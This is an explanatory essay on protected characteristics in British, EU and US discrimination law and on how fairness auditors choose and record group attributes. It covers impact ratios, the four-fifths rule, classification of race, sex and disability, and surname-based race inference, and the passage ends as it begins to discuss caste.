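# Protected characteristics: identity groups, markers of past disadvantage, and the choice of attributes for a fairness audit

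## What is a protected characteristic, and what does a fairness audit do with one?

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex or disability, that the law forbids using as a reason to treat someone worse. Lawyers also call it a ground of discrimination. An employer may reject an applicant for poor references or bad spelling, but breaks the law by rejecting her because she is a woman. Most traits are not protected, and the short list of those that are differs from one legal system to the next.

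A protected characteristic is an attribute such as sex, and each group within it, such as women or men, consists of the people who share one value of that attribute. The *Equality Act 2010*, Britain's main discrimination statute, makes this distinction: a person has the characteristic of sex by being a man or a woman, and two people share it when they are of the same sex. So everybody has a protected sex, age and race. People who speak of "protected groups" usually mean women or ethnic minorities, but a man whom an employer rejects for being a man can sue too. Disability is an exception: a person without a disability cannot claim discrimination merely because an employer treated disabled people better.

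Each listed trait names groups, so that a court can establish who was treated worse than whom, and also marks past disadvantage. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, list a history of social exclusion and stigma among the reasons courts distrust decisions based on traits like ethnicity. The legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan goes further, arguing that the overall point of discrimination law is to narrow the gaps in advantage between social groups, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*. But the statutes mostly name the groups and leave the past disadvantage implicit. The word "sex", for example, doesn't indicate which sex fared worse. Readers of a statute need to know that from history, as does anyone using a spreadsheet with a column headed "sex".

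### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic; the rough American equivalent is "disparate treatment". Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount a British case from the 1980s. An employee of St George's Hospital Medical School wrote a program to select the best applicants, hoping to make selection more consistent. He studied the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program until it mimicked them. The selectors had been marking down women and applicants who were not white, so he gave both groups negative weights. The Commission for Racial Equality, a public watchdog, concluded that the school had discriminated illegally.

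Indirect discrimination, roughly "disparate impact" in US law, comes from a rule that applies to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who hires only people with a high school diploma, in a place where fewer Black people than white people have finished high school. The rule excludes a larger share of Black applicants even if the employer never thinks about anyone's race.

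That alone does not make the rule unlawful. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, the claimant must show that the rule puts people who share her characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and that it puts her at that disadvantage too. The employer can then defend it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The American test is in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, which is part of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. The complaining party must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if the complaining party identifies an acceptable alternative practice and the employer refuses to adopt it. A diploma rule might well be lawful for a laboratory post but not for a cleaning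 job.

Philosophers disagree about whether the two kinds of discrimination are really one. The diploma rule can count as discrimination "because of" a trait if the phrase means only that the trait causally explains who lost out, but not if it means that the discriminator took the trait as a reason. The law avoids this dispute by prohibiting each kind separately, and the two prohibitions need not cover the same characteristics. Acas, the British workplace advice service, lists eight characteristics for indirect discrimination, omitting pregnancy and maternity from the nine that the Act protects.

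Past disadvantage matters in law mainly for indirect discrimination. In the example, the diploma rule hurts Black applicants only because fewer of them finished school. A selector can discriminate directly against members of any group, whatever its history, by marking them down.

### Which traits the law names

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius sort discrimination laws by how they list their grounds. A closed list is exhaustive, so the prohibition applies only to the traits on it. A semi-closed list gives examples and allows additions. An open provision names no grounds, as with Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which everyone is equal before the law. The table applies their scheme to five texts, including two, the British and American statutes, that their comparison does not cover.

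| Text | Where it applies | Grounds it names | Kind of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US) | Employment | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Closed |
| Equality Act 2010 (Britain) | Work, services, public functions, premises, education, associations | Sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, marriage and civil partnership | Closed |
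| Four EU directives | Employment for all the grounds; further areas for sex and for racial or ethnic origin | Racial or ethnic origin, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief | Closed |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 14 | The rights in the Convention | Race, colour, sex, religion, language, opinion, national or social origin, national minority, birth, property, "or other status" | Semi-closed |
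| EU Charter, Article 21 | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law | "Any ground such as" those of Article 14 (though not national origin), plus ethnic origin, genetic features, age, disability, sexual orientation | Semi-closed |

Only sex, race and religion appear in every row. The two semi-closed texts list property and language as grounds, but none of the closed texts do. Title VII leaves out age and disability, which separate American statutes cover. The Charter, from 2000, lists age, disability and sexual orientation, none of which appear in the 1950 Convention.

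The words "or other status" let the Convention cover new grounds that Article 14 does not list. For example, the European Court of Human Rights demands very weighty reasons for treating people differently by sexual orientation, which the article does not mention. But the Court reads the phrase in line with the listed grounds, so a new ground has to resemble them in some way. What kind of resemblance counts depends on the tests for admitting a ground.

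A closed list leaves no room for such an argument. Dutch insurers have charged people more for car insurance if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. No closed list includes apartment numbers, so a customer at 4A cannot claim direct discrimination. If most people with such addresses belonged to one ethnic group, she might be able to claim indirect discrimination. If they were a mixed group, the closed lists would not protect her, however silly or unfair the surcharge. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius worry about this gap because software that sorts people by correlation can create many such categories.

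The law also protects some traits on the same list more strongly than others, and a bare list of column names doesn't show these differences. Under the EU directives, an employer can generally excuse direct discrimination only for reasons set out in advance, such as a genuine occupational requirement. But EU and British law both let an employer justify even direct age discrimination as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In the US, Title VII lets employers treat religion, sex or national origin as a bona fide occupational qualification, meaning a trait the job really requires, but not race or color.

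### From trait to column

A fairness audit tests whether a decision system's outcomes, such as who gets an interview, or its errors differ between groups. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a lending model, or a panel of people with a scoring sheet. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 American enforcement actions over algorithms. In one, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that false matches were especially likely for women and for Black, Latino and Asian customers.

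To compare groups, an auditor needs the characteristic as a column of data, called the protected attribute. Somebody has to choose the possible values and assign one to each person in the records. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of the mathematical definitions of fairness, treat this as one of the choices that come before any mathematics. Much of the research they survey uses a single column with two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. In employment, credit and housing, the law lists candidate attributes. Elsewhere, they write, an attribute may count as sensitive because of "specific histories of oppression", the task at hand and the setting where the model is used. A protected characteristic therefore both identifies groups and, through the label "disadvantaged", refers to their history.

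In the United States, a government form has done much to determine which characteristics employers record. Since 1966, private companies with at least 100 employees have had to file the EEO-1 each year with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces job discrimination law. Companies report how many men and women they employ in ten broad job categories, and how many workers of each race and ethnicity (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement, subject to public comment and a final decision. The form covers only employees, but an audit of hiring needs the same data for applicants, including those who were not hired.

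Age is harder to record in a column than some other characteristics because it has no natural groups. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, an age group can be a single age or any range. In a case that Chien and colleagues include, the EEOC alleged that recruiting software at the tutoring company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60. If an auditor had split those applicants at 40, the older group would have included people in their forties and early fifties, whom the software allegedly did not reject for their age, and the gap between the groups would have looked smaller. A column for age alone would also not have shown that the cut-off was five years lower for women.

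Sometimes a dataset has no column for the protected characteristic an auditor wants to examine. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits, with exceptions, processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that many methods for reducing discrimination assume an organisation holds these data. Sex and age are not on the prohibited list, so a European auditor may well find that they are the only protected characteristics recorded.

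### The impact ratio

The commonest calculation is short. Take a screening test that 100 men and 100 women sit. Fifty men advance and 35 women do, which gives selection rates of 0.50 and 0.35. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

Women advance at 70 per cent of the men's rate. When there are more than two groups, the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate.

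American regulators compare this figure with 0.80 under the "four-fifths rule", which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), enforcement agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and the 2024 edition keeps the same threshold. In the example, 40 women would have had to advance to reach it. Chien and colleagues criticize machine-learning researchers for giving the rule far too much weight and often presenting it as the legal test, when the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb". The British statute sets no numerical threshold and refers only to a "particular disadvantage".

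The rule may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the office reasoned that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects alone and so push them towards decisions based on race. The federal personnel office then removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules on the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

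Rescission would remove the threshold but leave the statute in place. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991, and an agency cannot repeal it. The Office of Legal Counsel would read that test very narrowly, applying it only to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, but its opinions do not bind the courts. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that Title VII remains one of the few tools for holding automated hiring to account. In her words, the question for any screening device under the statute is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

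An auditor cannot answer that question from an impact ratio. A ratio of 0.70 shows that women advanced less often than men at this step, among these applicants. It does not show whether the test is a good one for the job or whether anyone treated a woman worse because she was a woman, and it omits people who never reached the test. Mitchell and colleagues make this last point about prediction models, writing that a system can meet a fairness criterion on the people it scores even though the process that selected those people was unfair. A ratio near 1 does not rule out discrimination either, because rejecting one woman for her sex is direct discrimination even if women as a group do well.

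The ratio does not account for sample size. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.70, and by the standard test for comparing two proportions, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in thirty. If 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women advance, the ratio is still 0.70, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in three. The result also depends on whether the audit compares passes or failures. If 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above four-fifths, yet five times as many women as men fail.

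An employer who finds a bad ratio cannot legally fix it by, for example, lowering the pass mark for women, because Title VII forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The employer has to look for a different test or show that this one is necessary.

The calculation is the same whichever group does worse. If 50 women and 35 men had advanced, the ratio would still be 0.70. The calculation shows which group did worse this time, but not which group did worse historically.

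## Who counts as a member of a protected group, and who decides?

Before an auditor can divide the women's selection rate by the men's, someone has to sort the applicants into women and men. This is easy for most people and most characteristics, but courts, census offices and companies use different tests, which can put the same person in different groups.

There are four common ways to determine who belongs to a protected group. An organisation can ask people which group they belong to (self-identification). Someone else can judge by appearance, accent or name (ascription). An official record, such as a birth certificate, may show a person's group. An organisation with none of these can still estimate membership from facts that correlate with it, such as a surname and an address (statistical inference).

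Suppose a man with a Black father and a white mother ticks both "Black" and "white" on the census form. A police officer who stops him writes "Black". The clerk who registered his birth wrote "white", copying his mother's race. A program that estimates race from his Irish surname and his address in a mostly white suburb gives him a 90 per cent chance of being white. Everyone followed the method they had, and an auditor could find any of these answers in a column headed "race".

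Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that the race in American police data may come from the person, from state records or from an officer's observation, and that one person's race can change between records within a single jurisdiction. The best-known dataset in fairness research comes from a 2016 ProPublica investigation into how COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, treated Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. One of the journalists later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified anyone's race.

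US census interviewers decided what race people were until 1960, when the Census Bureau began asking people to identify themselves. The race figures for 1950 and 1960 therefore measure different things, even though the column kept its name.

### White persons and Arabs

For more than 150 years American courts had to decide who was white, because federal law limited naturalisation by race. The 1790 law admitted "free white persons", and Congress later added people of African birth or descent. Bhagat Singh Thind, born in Amritsar, Punjab, obtained a certificate of citizenship from a federal court in Oregon, and the government sued to cancel it.

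Thind had a decent argument, because three months earlier the Supreme Court had turned down a Japanese applicant on the ground that "white persons" meant the Caucasian race, and many ethnologists classed north Indians as Caucasian. His lawyers cited Blumenbach, the eighteenth-century anatomist who divided humanity into five races. They added that caste rules had kept intermarriage in India comparatively rare.

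In *United States v. Bhagat Singh Thind* (1923), the US Supreme Court ruled that Thind, an Indian immigrant, was not white and so could not be naturalised. Justice Sutherland wrote that judges should read the words "free white persons" in the naturalisation law "in accordance with the understanding of the common man". The experts disagreed even on the number of races: Blumenbach had five, another authority four and a third twenty-nine. Sutherland thought the average white American would be astonished to learn which peoples the ethnologists had put in his race. Membership therefore depended on ascription, since Thind was white only if people who already passed as white would have recognised him as one of them. Congress opened naturalisation to Indians in 1946 and abolished the racial test in 1952.

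In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), an Iraqi-born professor who had been denied tenure at a Pennsylvania college wanted the US Supreme Court to find that he was not simply Caucasian. He had missed the deadline for suing under Title VII, so he had to rely on a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 that gives everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Courts read this provision as banning only racial discrimination. The college argued that Arabs are Caucasians and that the provision does not cover discrimination by one Caucasian against another.

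The justices unanimously disagreed. Justice White found Finns, Basques, Germans, Jews and Arabs described as races in the dictionaries and encyclopedias of the period, and members of Congress had spoken the same way in the debates. He concluded that Congress meant to protect people from intentional discrimination "solely because of their ancestry or ethnic characteristics", whether or not modern scientists would call it racial. A distinctive appearance was not necessary. Al-Khazraji still had to prove that the college acted because he was born an Arab, and not solely because of his birthplace or religion. Justice Brennan pointed out that the line between ancestry and national origin is often hard to draw.

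In both cases the justices set aside the science of race and asked how people commonly used the law's words when Congress passed it. This test excluded Thind because "white" had a narrow meaning in 1790, and it helped Al-Khazraji because "race" had a broad one in 1866. For a law against discrimination, ordinary usage seems a better guide than science, because an employer who turns Arabs away does the same harm however an anthropologist would classify them.

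The US federal statistical standard of 1977, by contrast, had five groups and classified Arabs as white. The government added a Middle Eastern or North African category only in 2024. An auditor who relied on a standard race column in 1987 would have counted Al-Khazraji as white and compared him with Black, Hispanic and Asian colleagues, and so could not have detected discrimination against Arabs.

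British law considers both how people identify themselves and how others identify them. The *Equality Act 2010 draft code of practice* (2026), from Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, sets out the courts' test for an ethnic group. The group must be a community that "regards itself and is regarded by others" as distinct, with a long shared history and its own cultural tradition. Sikhs, Jewish people and Irish Travellers meet the test. A person can join such a group by marriage and can also leave it.

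### The meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act

In Britain, the hardest dispute over membership has been about sex, and whether a later official record can override an earlier one. Under the Gender Recognition Act 2004, trans adults can apply for a gender recognition certificate. They must show that they have or have had gender dysphoria, have lived in their acquired gender for two years, and intend to do so until death. The House of Commons Library explains in *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act* (2026) that the certificate changes a person's legal sex "for all purposes", with exceptions, and that the holder's birth certificate changes to match.

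People disagreed about whether "all purposes" included the Equality Act. A 2018 Scottish law set an objective for women to hold half the non-executive seats on public boards, and ministers' guidance counted trans women with certificates as women. The campaign group For Women Scotland challenged the guidance, lost in two Scottish courts, and won a unanimous ruling in the UK Supreme Court in April 2025.

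According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Act refer to biological sex, meaning sex at birth. Much of the reasoning concerned whether the Act would still work if a gender recognition certificate changed a person's sex under it. The pregnancy provisions protect women, so they would not have covered a pregnant trans man with a certificate. Employers and service providers would have had to distinguish trans people with certificates from those without, although they could not ask for this private information. The judges also thought this reading would interfere with lesbian-only associations and cause trouble for single-sex hostels, changing rooms and sport. They refused to let "woman" mean one thing in the pregnancy sections and another elsewhere. For Women Scotland (2025) stresses the Court's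 remark that the words "were always intended to mean" biological sex.

Trans people keep two kinds of protection. Gender reassignment is a separate characteristic, which a person has as soon as they propose to change sex, without surgery or a certificate. A trans woman can also claim sex discrimination if someone treats her worse because they perceive her as a woman. So within one statute, birth determines a person's sex, their own decision largely determines whether they have the characteristic of gender reassignment, and the discriminator's belief can support a claim. These criteria can reasonably differ because whether someone should count towards a quota for women is a different question from whether an employer wronged her.

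The EHRC then rewrote its guidance for services and associations. Its 2011 code had advised providers of single-sex services to treat trans people according to the gender in which they presented. In the May draft of the new code, a trans woman with a certificate is a man for the purposes of the Act. The new code came into force on 5 August 2026, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson in *EHRC's updated statutory code of practice now in force* (2026). Baker McKenzie, another firm, notes in *United Kingdom updated EHRC services code now in effect* (2026) that the code imposes no legal obligations itself, but that parties can use it in evidence.

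The main dispute is over services that admit women and trans women but no other men. According to *'Forced to live my life in fear'* (2026), by Good Law Project, a campaign group that opposes the Code, the EHRC considers such a service "very likely" to be discriminatory. Associations such as Girlguiding may still include trans women.

Supporters of the Code think the old guidance was wrong from the start. Sex Matters, a group that campaigns for single-sex services, argues in its *Briefing on the draft code of practice* (2026) that the case-by-case approach of 2011 was unworkable for providers and ignored other people's rights. The group highlights the EHRC's view that a woman can reasonably object to a man's presence when she is undressing or in a vulnerable situation. It also reads the Code to mean that offering only mixed-sex services in such situations could amount to discrimination against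 women. In November 2026 the EHRC's chair complained that people were stoking fear about the Code, according to Holyrood's *EHRC chair* (2026).

Critics reply that the EHRC has misread the law and left inclusive services with an impossible choice. In the same month, two trans women and a Leeds support service for survivors of sexual violence brought a legal challenge. The service has always accepted trans women and reports no serious problems. If anyone objects, it can refer them to other local services. It argues that the Code forces it to either exclude trans women or open to all men. Ziegler (2026) reports in *UN experts warn revised UK Equality Act puts transgender people at risk* that UN human rights experts also object to that choice. Both trans claimants have certificates and are not widely out, and they fear that the Code will expose them. The Supreme Court settled what "woman" means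 in the Act, but the challengers want a court to decide the separate question of whether a service for women may also admit some people outside that definition.

How trans people are classified will rarely affect an audit's impact ratio for women and men. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, about 0.5 per cent of respondents reported a gender identity different from their sex registered at birth, and the statistics office later warned that some had probably misunderstood the question. But an audit with a single column for sex cannot show how trans applicants fared, regardless of how that column was filled in.

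### Impairments and barriers

People can agree on every fact about someone's body and still disagree about whether that person is disabled. On the medical model, disability is a condition of the body or mind that a doctor can diagnose. British disabled activists developed the social model in the 1970s. They separated impairment, such as being unable to walk, from disability, which they saw as the exclusion that stairs, timetables and other people's attitudes create. On this view, a wheelchair user in a building with ramps and lifts still has an impairment, but nothing in the building disables her. Some disabled scholars, including Tom Shakespeare, object that pain and fatigue would limit people even in a perfectly designed world.

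The British definition is closer to the medical model. To qualify, a person must have a physical or mental impairment with a substantial, long-term adverse effect on normal day-to-day activities, where "long-term" means at least 12 months or the rest of the person's life. The EHRC advises looking at what the person cannot do, or can do only with difficulty, without balancing this against what they can do. Cancer, HIV and multiple sclerosis count from diagnosis. Someone whose depression responds well to medication still counts if it would return without the medication, but someone whose poor eyesight is corrected by glasses does not.

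Other parts of the law fit the social model better. A severe disfigurement automatically counts as a disability, even if the person is held back mainly by how others react. An employer can also break the law by rejecting an applicant because it wrongly believes he is disabled.

A form that asks "Are you disabled?" will therefore miss some people the Act covers. Many people with diabetes, epilepsy or long-term depression don't think of themselves as disabled and will answer no.

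### Social position and personal identity

The philosopher Sally Haslanger bases her account of race and gender on how others treat people. In *Gender and Race* (2000), she defines a woman, roughly, as someone whom others systematically subordinate because of real or imagined bodily features that they take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. Similarly, a group is a race when others treat its members as inferior or superior because of bodily features that supposedly reveal ancestry from some part of the world. On this account, race and gender are positions in a hierarchy, and a person can occupy one without ever thinking about it.

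Benthall and Haynes make a similar argument about data in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018). They complain that analysts treat "Black" and "white", or "male" and "female", as mere labels of personal identity rather than as ranked social statuses. A spreadsheet column contains both values but doesn't show that one group has ranked above the other.

Haslanger's definition leaves out how people see themselves. Katharine Jenkins, in *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016), raises the case of a trans woman whom nobody around her regards as a woman. Under Haslanger's definition, she isn't a woman, however settled her own identity. Jenkins thinks this is a serious fault in a theory that should serve feminist politics, and proposes two concepts of gender, one for social position and one for identity. Haslanger accepts another awkward result of her definition, that a woman who escaped subordination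 entirely would not count as a woman.

Social position seems a better basis for finding discrimination, since discriminators act on what they perceive. But an auditor cannot simply adopt Haslanger's definition, because defining group membership partly by subordination assumes the disadvantage that the audit should test for. The auditor has to define the groups by something else, such as appearance or ancestry.

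### Race on file, before and after prison

If people judge others' race partly by social position, a change in someone's position might change how others classify them. Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner tested this in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (2012), using a survey that began in 1979 with 12,686 young Americans and interviewed them repeatedly. Until 1998, interviewers usually recorded each person's race as Black, white or other at the end of the interview. About 20 per cent of the people had their recorded race change at least once. Among people whom interviewers had previously classified the same way, those who had since been to prison, lost work or fallen into poverty were more likely to be classified as Black and less likely to be classified as white.

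In 2016, Richard Alba and colleagues replied that the changes clustered among Hispanic people and people of mixed ancestry, while race stayed fixed for most others. In another reply that year, Rory Kramer and colleagues attributed the changes to measurement error. Such error can matter even when it is random, because random errors may not cancel out.

Random errors in recording race can make prison seem to change people's race, as an invented example shows. Suppose nobody's race ever changes, and interviewers record the wrong race 2 per cent of the time, at random. In a population of 80,000 white and 20,000 Black people, they record 78,800 people as white one year, of whom 400 are really Black. Then 2 per cent of the white people and 10 per cent of the Black people go to prison. Among those recorded as white, the 400 therefore make up a larger share of the prisoners than of the rest. The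 next year interviewers record most of the 400 correctly. Of the people recorded as white the year before, 4.4 per cent of the prisoners are now recorded as Black, against 2.4 per cent of the rest. The difference arises because a larger share of the prisoners had been recorded wrongly the year before.

Saperstein and Penner replied that the word "error" assumes a person has a true race, which the interviewer got wrong. Their objection is reasonable for perceived race, because a new employer may form the same impression as a new interviewer. But the invented example produces the main pattern without any effect of prison on perception, so the pattern alone cannot show that prison changes how others see a person's race. It seems fair to conclude that observers sometimes disagree about a person's race, especially for people of mixed or Hispanic ancestry, and that how much status contributes is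 still an open question.

Whether race is self-reported or recorded by someone else, it is safer for an auditor to use a record made before the decision under audit. If a clerk records race after an arrest, the arrest may influence the entry, which would make a comparison of arrest rates by race partly circular. Self-report doesn't remove the risk entirely, since Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people's own racial identification changed with their arrest records.

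### How fairness researchers have defined race

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, checked how carefully researchers who measure racial bias decide who belongs to each racial group. They read 60 papers on fairness and race from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of the field's main conference, now called FAccT.

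Only 24 of the papers used specific racial categories, and they used 14 different schemes. The most common, in 11 papers, was Black and white. Others split people into white and non-white, or Black and non-Black, and two papers on computer vision used skin tone. None used the exact categories of the US census. Only three of the 24 explained how they classified multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one put them in "other", and one left them out. Only nine gave any reason for their scheme.

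Researchers often chose their categories for practical reasons. Some took whatever categories the data came with, and others needed two groups because their algorithm could handle only two. One paper, whose data had no sensitive attribute, used the first two-valued column instead. That may be harmless when the aim is to test the mathematics, but readers can't learn anything about race from the results.

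The choice of groups can decide the result of an audit. Suppose 100 white, 100 Asian and 100 Black applicants take a test, and 50, 60 and 35 of them pass. Three of the schemes that Abdu and colleagues found would give these answers:

| Groups compared | Pass rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White and non-white | 50% and 47.5% | 0.95 |
| Black and white | 35% and 50% | 0.70 |
| Black, white and Asian | 35%, 50% and 60% | 0.58 for Black applicants |

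A company that wanted a favorable audit result would pick the top row. Abdu and colleagues warn that this could happen but don't accuse anyone of doing it. They accept that studies may use different categories, as long as researchers explain why the groups matter in that setting. Their sample covers only the early years of one conference, and they make no claim about the field since then.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

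Many organisations hold no data on race at all, sometimes because the law restricts collecting it. American regulators and researchers then often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which estimates race from a surname and an address:

P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first factor on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the race. Census tables list this share for common surnames. The second is the share of all members of that race who live in the place, usually a block or small neighbourhood. The analyst multiplies the two for each race and scales the results so they add up to 1.

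Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and a certain area holds 0.02 per cent of the country's Black residents and 0.005 per cent of its white residents.

Black: 0.40 × 0.0002 = 0.00008

White: 0.60 × 0.00005 = 0.00003

Probability of being Black: 0.00008 ÷ (0.00008 + 0.00003) = 0.73

Based on the surname alone, the person was more likely to be white, with a 40 per cent probability of being Black. But a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in this area, which raises that probability to about 73 per cent.

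The multiplication is valid only if surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race, but they are often related. For example, people with Vietnamese surnames tend to live near other Vietnamese families, not just near Asian families in general.

Regulators have relied on the method in cases involving large sums. In 2013 the car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million after American authorities used it to argue that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid higher mark-ups on their loans. The authorities needed the method because car lenders generally could not ask applicants their race.

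Errors in guessing people's race distort the gap an auditor measures, and random errors shrink it. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The auditor's labels are correct for 73 per cent of the people labelled Black and 90 per cent of those labelled white. If mislabelled people are approved at the same rate as others of their race, the auditor will find approval rates of 58.5 per cent for white applicants and 49 per cent for Black applicants. The measured ratio is then 0.84, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule even though its true ratio is below the 0.8 threshold.

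But the mistakes depend on where people live, and that can make the gap look too wide. In the same example, the lender has 1,000 applicants of each race. Half the Black applicants live in mostly Black areas, where 35 per cent get loans, and half in richer, mostly white areas, where 55 per cent do. An auditor who infers race from area labels the second half white. The apparent rates are then 35 per cent for applicants labelled Black and 58.3 per cent for those labelled white, a ratio of 0.60, when the true ratio is still 0.75.

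An auditor can avoid a crude cut-off by using the probabilities as weights, so that one person counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. This doesn't solve the problem of richer Black applicants in white areas. The best check is to ask a sample of applicants their race and see how far off the estimates are, and in which direction.

### Matching the measure to the harm

The right measure of race for an audit depends on how the harm would occur, so the auditor has to start there. Hanna and colleagues adapt a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth that matches measures of race to the outcomes they suit. The table draws on this scheme and adds a row for family history.

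| What the auditor suspects | What matters | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Guards or police single people out on sight | Race as strangers perceive it | An observer's judgement at first glance |
| Employers or landlords reject people after a call or an application | Race as accent, language or surname suggests it | An observer's judgement after contact, or from the name |
| A rule about savings or schooling penalises inherited disadvantage | Family history | Questions about parents and grandparents |
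| A service ignores what people value or whom they identify with | The person's own identity | An open question, without fixed boxes |

The rows can give different results for the man with the Black father and the white mother. A shop guard sees a Black man. An employer who reads his Irish surname on an application may assume he is white. His family's savings depend on what his parents and grandparents were able to earn and keep, which neither his appearance nor his surname reveals.

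The same approach works for other characteristics. If recruiters may be rejecting women because of their first names, the auditor needs to know which sex each name suggests, regardless of the sex on the applicant's birth certificate. If a building has no lift, the auditor needs to know who cannot climb stairs, which a column for "disabled" would not reliably show.

Most employers have only the box a person ticked on a form. This answer is a reasonable default because people usually tick the box that others would have ticked for them. It is least reliable for people of mixed ancestry and for groups without a box of their own. In those cases, an auditor who suspects discrimination based on appearance should have several people independently classify the applicants' photographs, and report how often they disagreed.

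## How does a group category stand in for past disadvantage?

When lawmakers put race on their lists of protected characteristics, they had in mind disadvantages such as grandparents being unable to get a mortgage, schools having too few teachers, and people being turned down because of their race. An applicant who ticks "Black" on a form doesn't tell the employer whether any of these apply to her. Officials in some countries go further and use group membership to decide who gets help, treating it as an indicator of disadvantage, much as a postcode can indicate income. Membership is easy to check and is an accurate indicator for many people, but it is inaccurate for many others.

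### What discrimination law is for

Khaitan (2015), in *A Theory of Discrimination Law*, illustrates how odd discrimination law can look: an employer may generally fire someone for being a Sagittarius, but could end up in court for requiring a college degree. Firing people by star sign is much less reasonable than asking for a degree, so the law can't mainly be a ban on unreasonable decisions. Khaitan thinks it exists to reduce "abiding, pervasive, and substantial relative group disadvantage". Sagittarians do about as well in life as Capricorns, so they have no such disadvantage to reduce, but a degree requirement may widen a gap that already exists between groups.

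Relative disadvantage is a gap between matching groups, such as women and men, rather than a shortfall from a fixed standard of living. The gap has to last, so a group that has two bad years doesn't qualify. It also has to be large, and it has to affect many parts of life, so left-handed people's trouble with scissors doesn't count.

In the chapter *The Point of Discrimination Law*, Khaitan argues that such gaps matter because they reduce people's freedom, not because unequal shares are bad in themselves. On this account, people need four things to live well: the goods that keep them alive, freedom from interference, a decent range of worthwhile opportunities, and self-respect. Belonging to a disadvantaged group puts the last three at risk.

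This account fits indirect discrimination better than it fits a man's claim that an employer rejected him for being a man. Whether the law should protect him at all is a separate dispute. O'Cinneide (2016), in *Justifying Discrimination Law*, admires the book but thinks parts of it miss some of the law's complexity and the moral concerns behind it. One such concern is surely the individual's own complaint, which doesn't depend on how the rest of the group is doing.

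In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman starts from the wrong done to the individual. In one of her examples, a school principal tells students with surnames from A to M to sit on the left of the auditorium and the rest to sit on the right, and nobody minds much. If the principal sends Black students to one side and white students to the other, the seats are just as good, but the history of racial mistreatment makes the order demeaning, meaning that it treats the Black students as lesser people. Hellman gives special weight to traits with a history of mistreatment or current social disadvantage, because distinctions based on them are more likely to demean.

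Hellman and Khaitan differ on whether past disadvantage is enough to make a trait special. Jewish Americans, for example, earn more on average than other Americans and stay in education longer. Hellman would still count the trait as special because of their history. Khaitan would also require a lasting disadvantage today, which wouldn't show in their income but might take the form of hostility and violence.

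### How a gap outlives its cause

Neither account explains how treatment that ended long ago can still affect who gets a job today. Researchers have traced one such chain of causes in some detail in India's caste system. Castes are hereditary groups, traditionally ranked and tied to occupations. Higher castes treated people at the bottom as "untouchable", believing that their touch was polluting. Many members of the lowest castes now call themselves Dalits.

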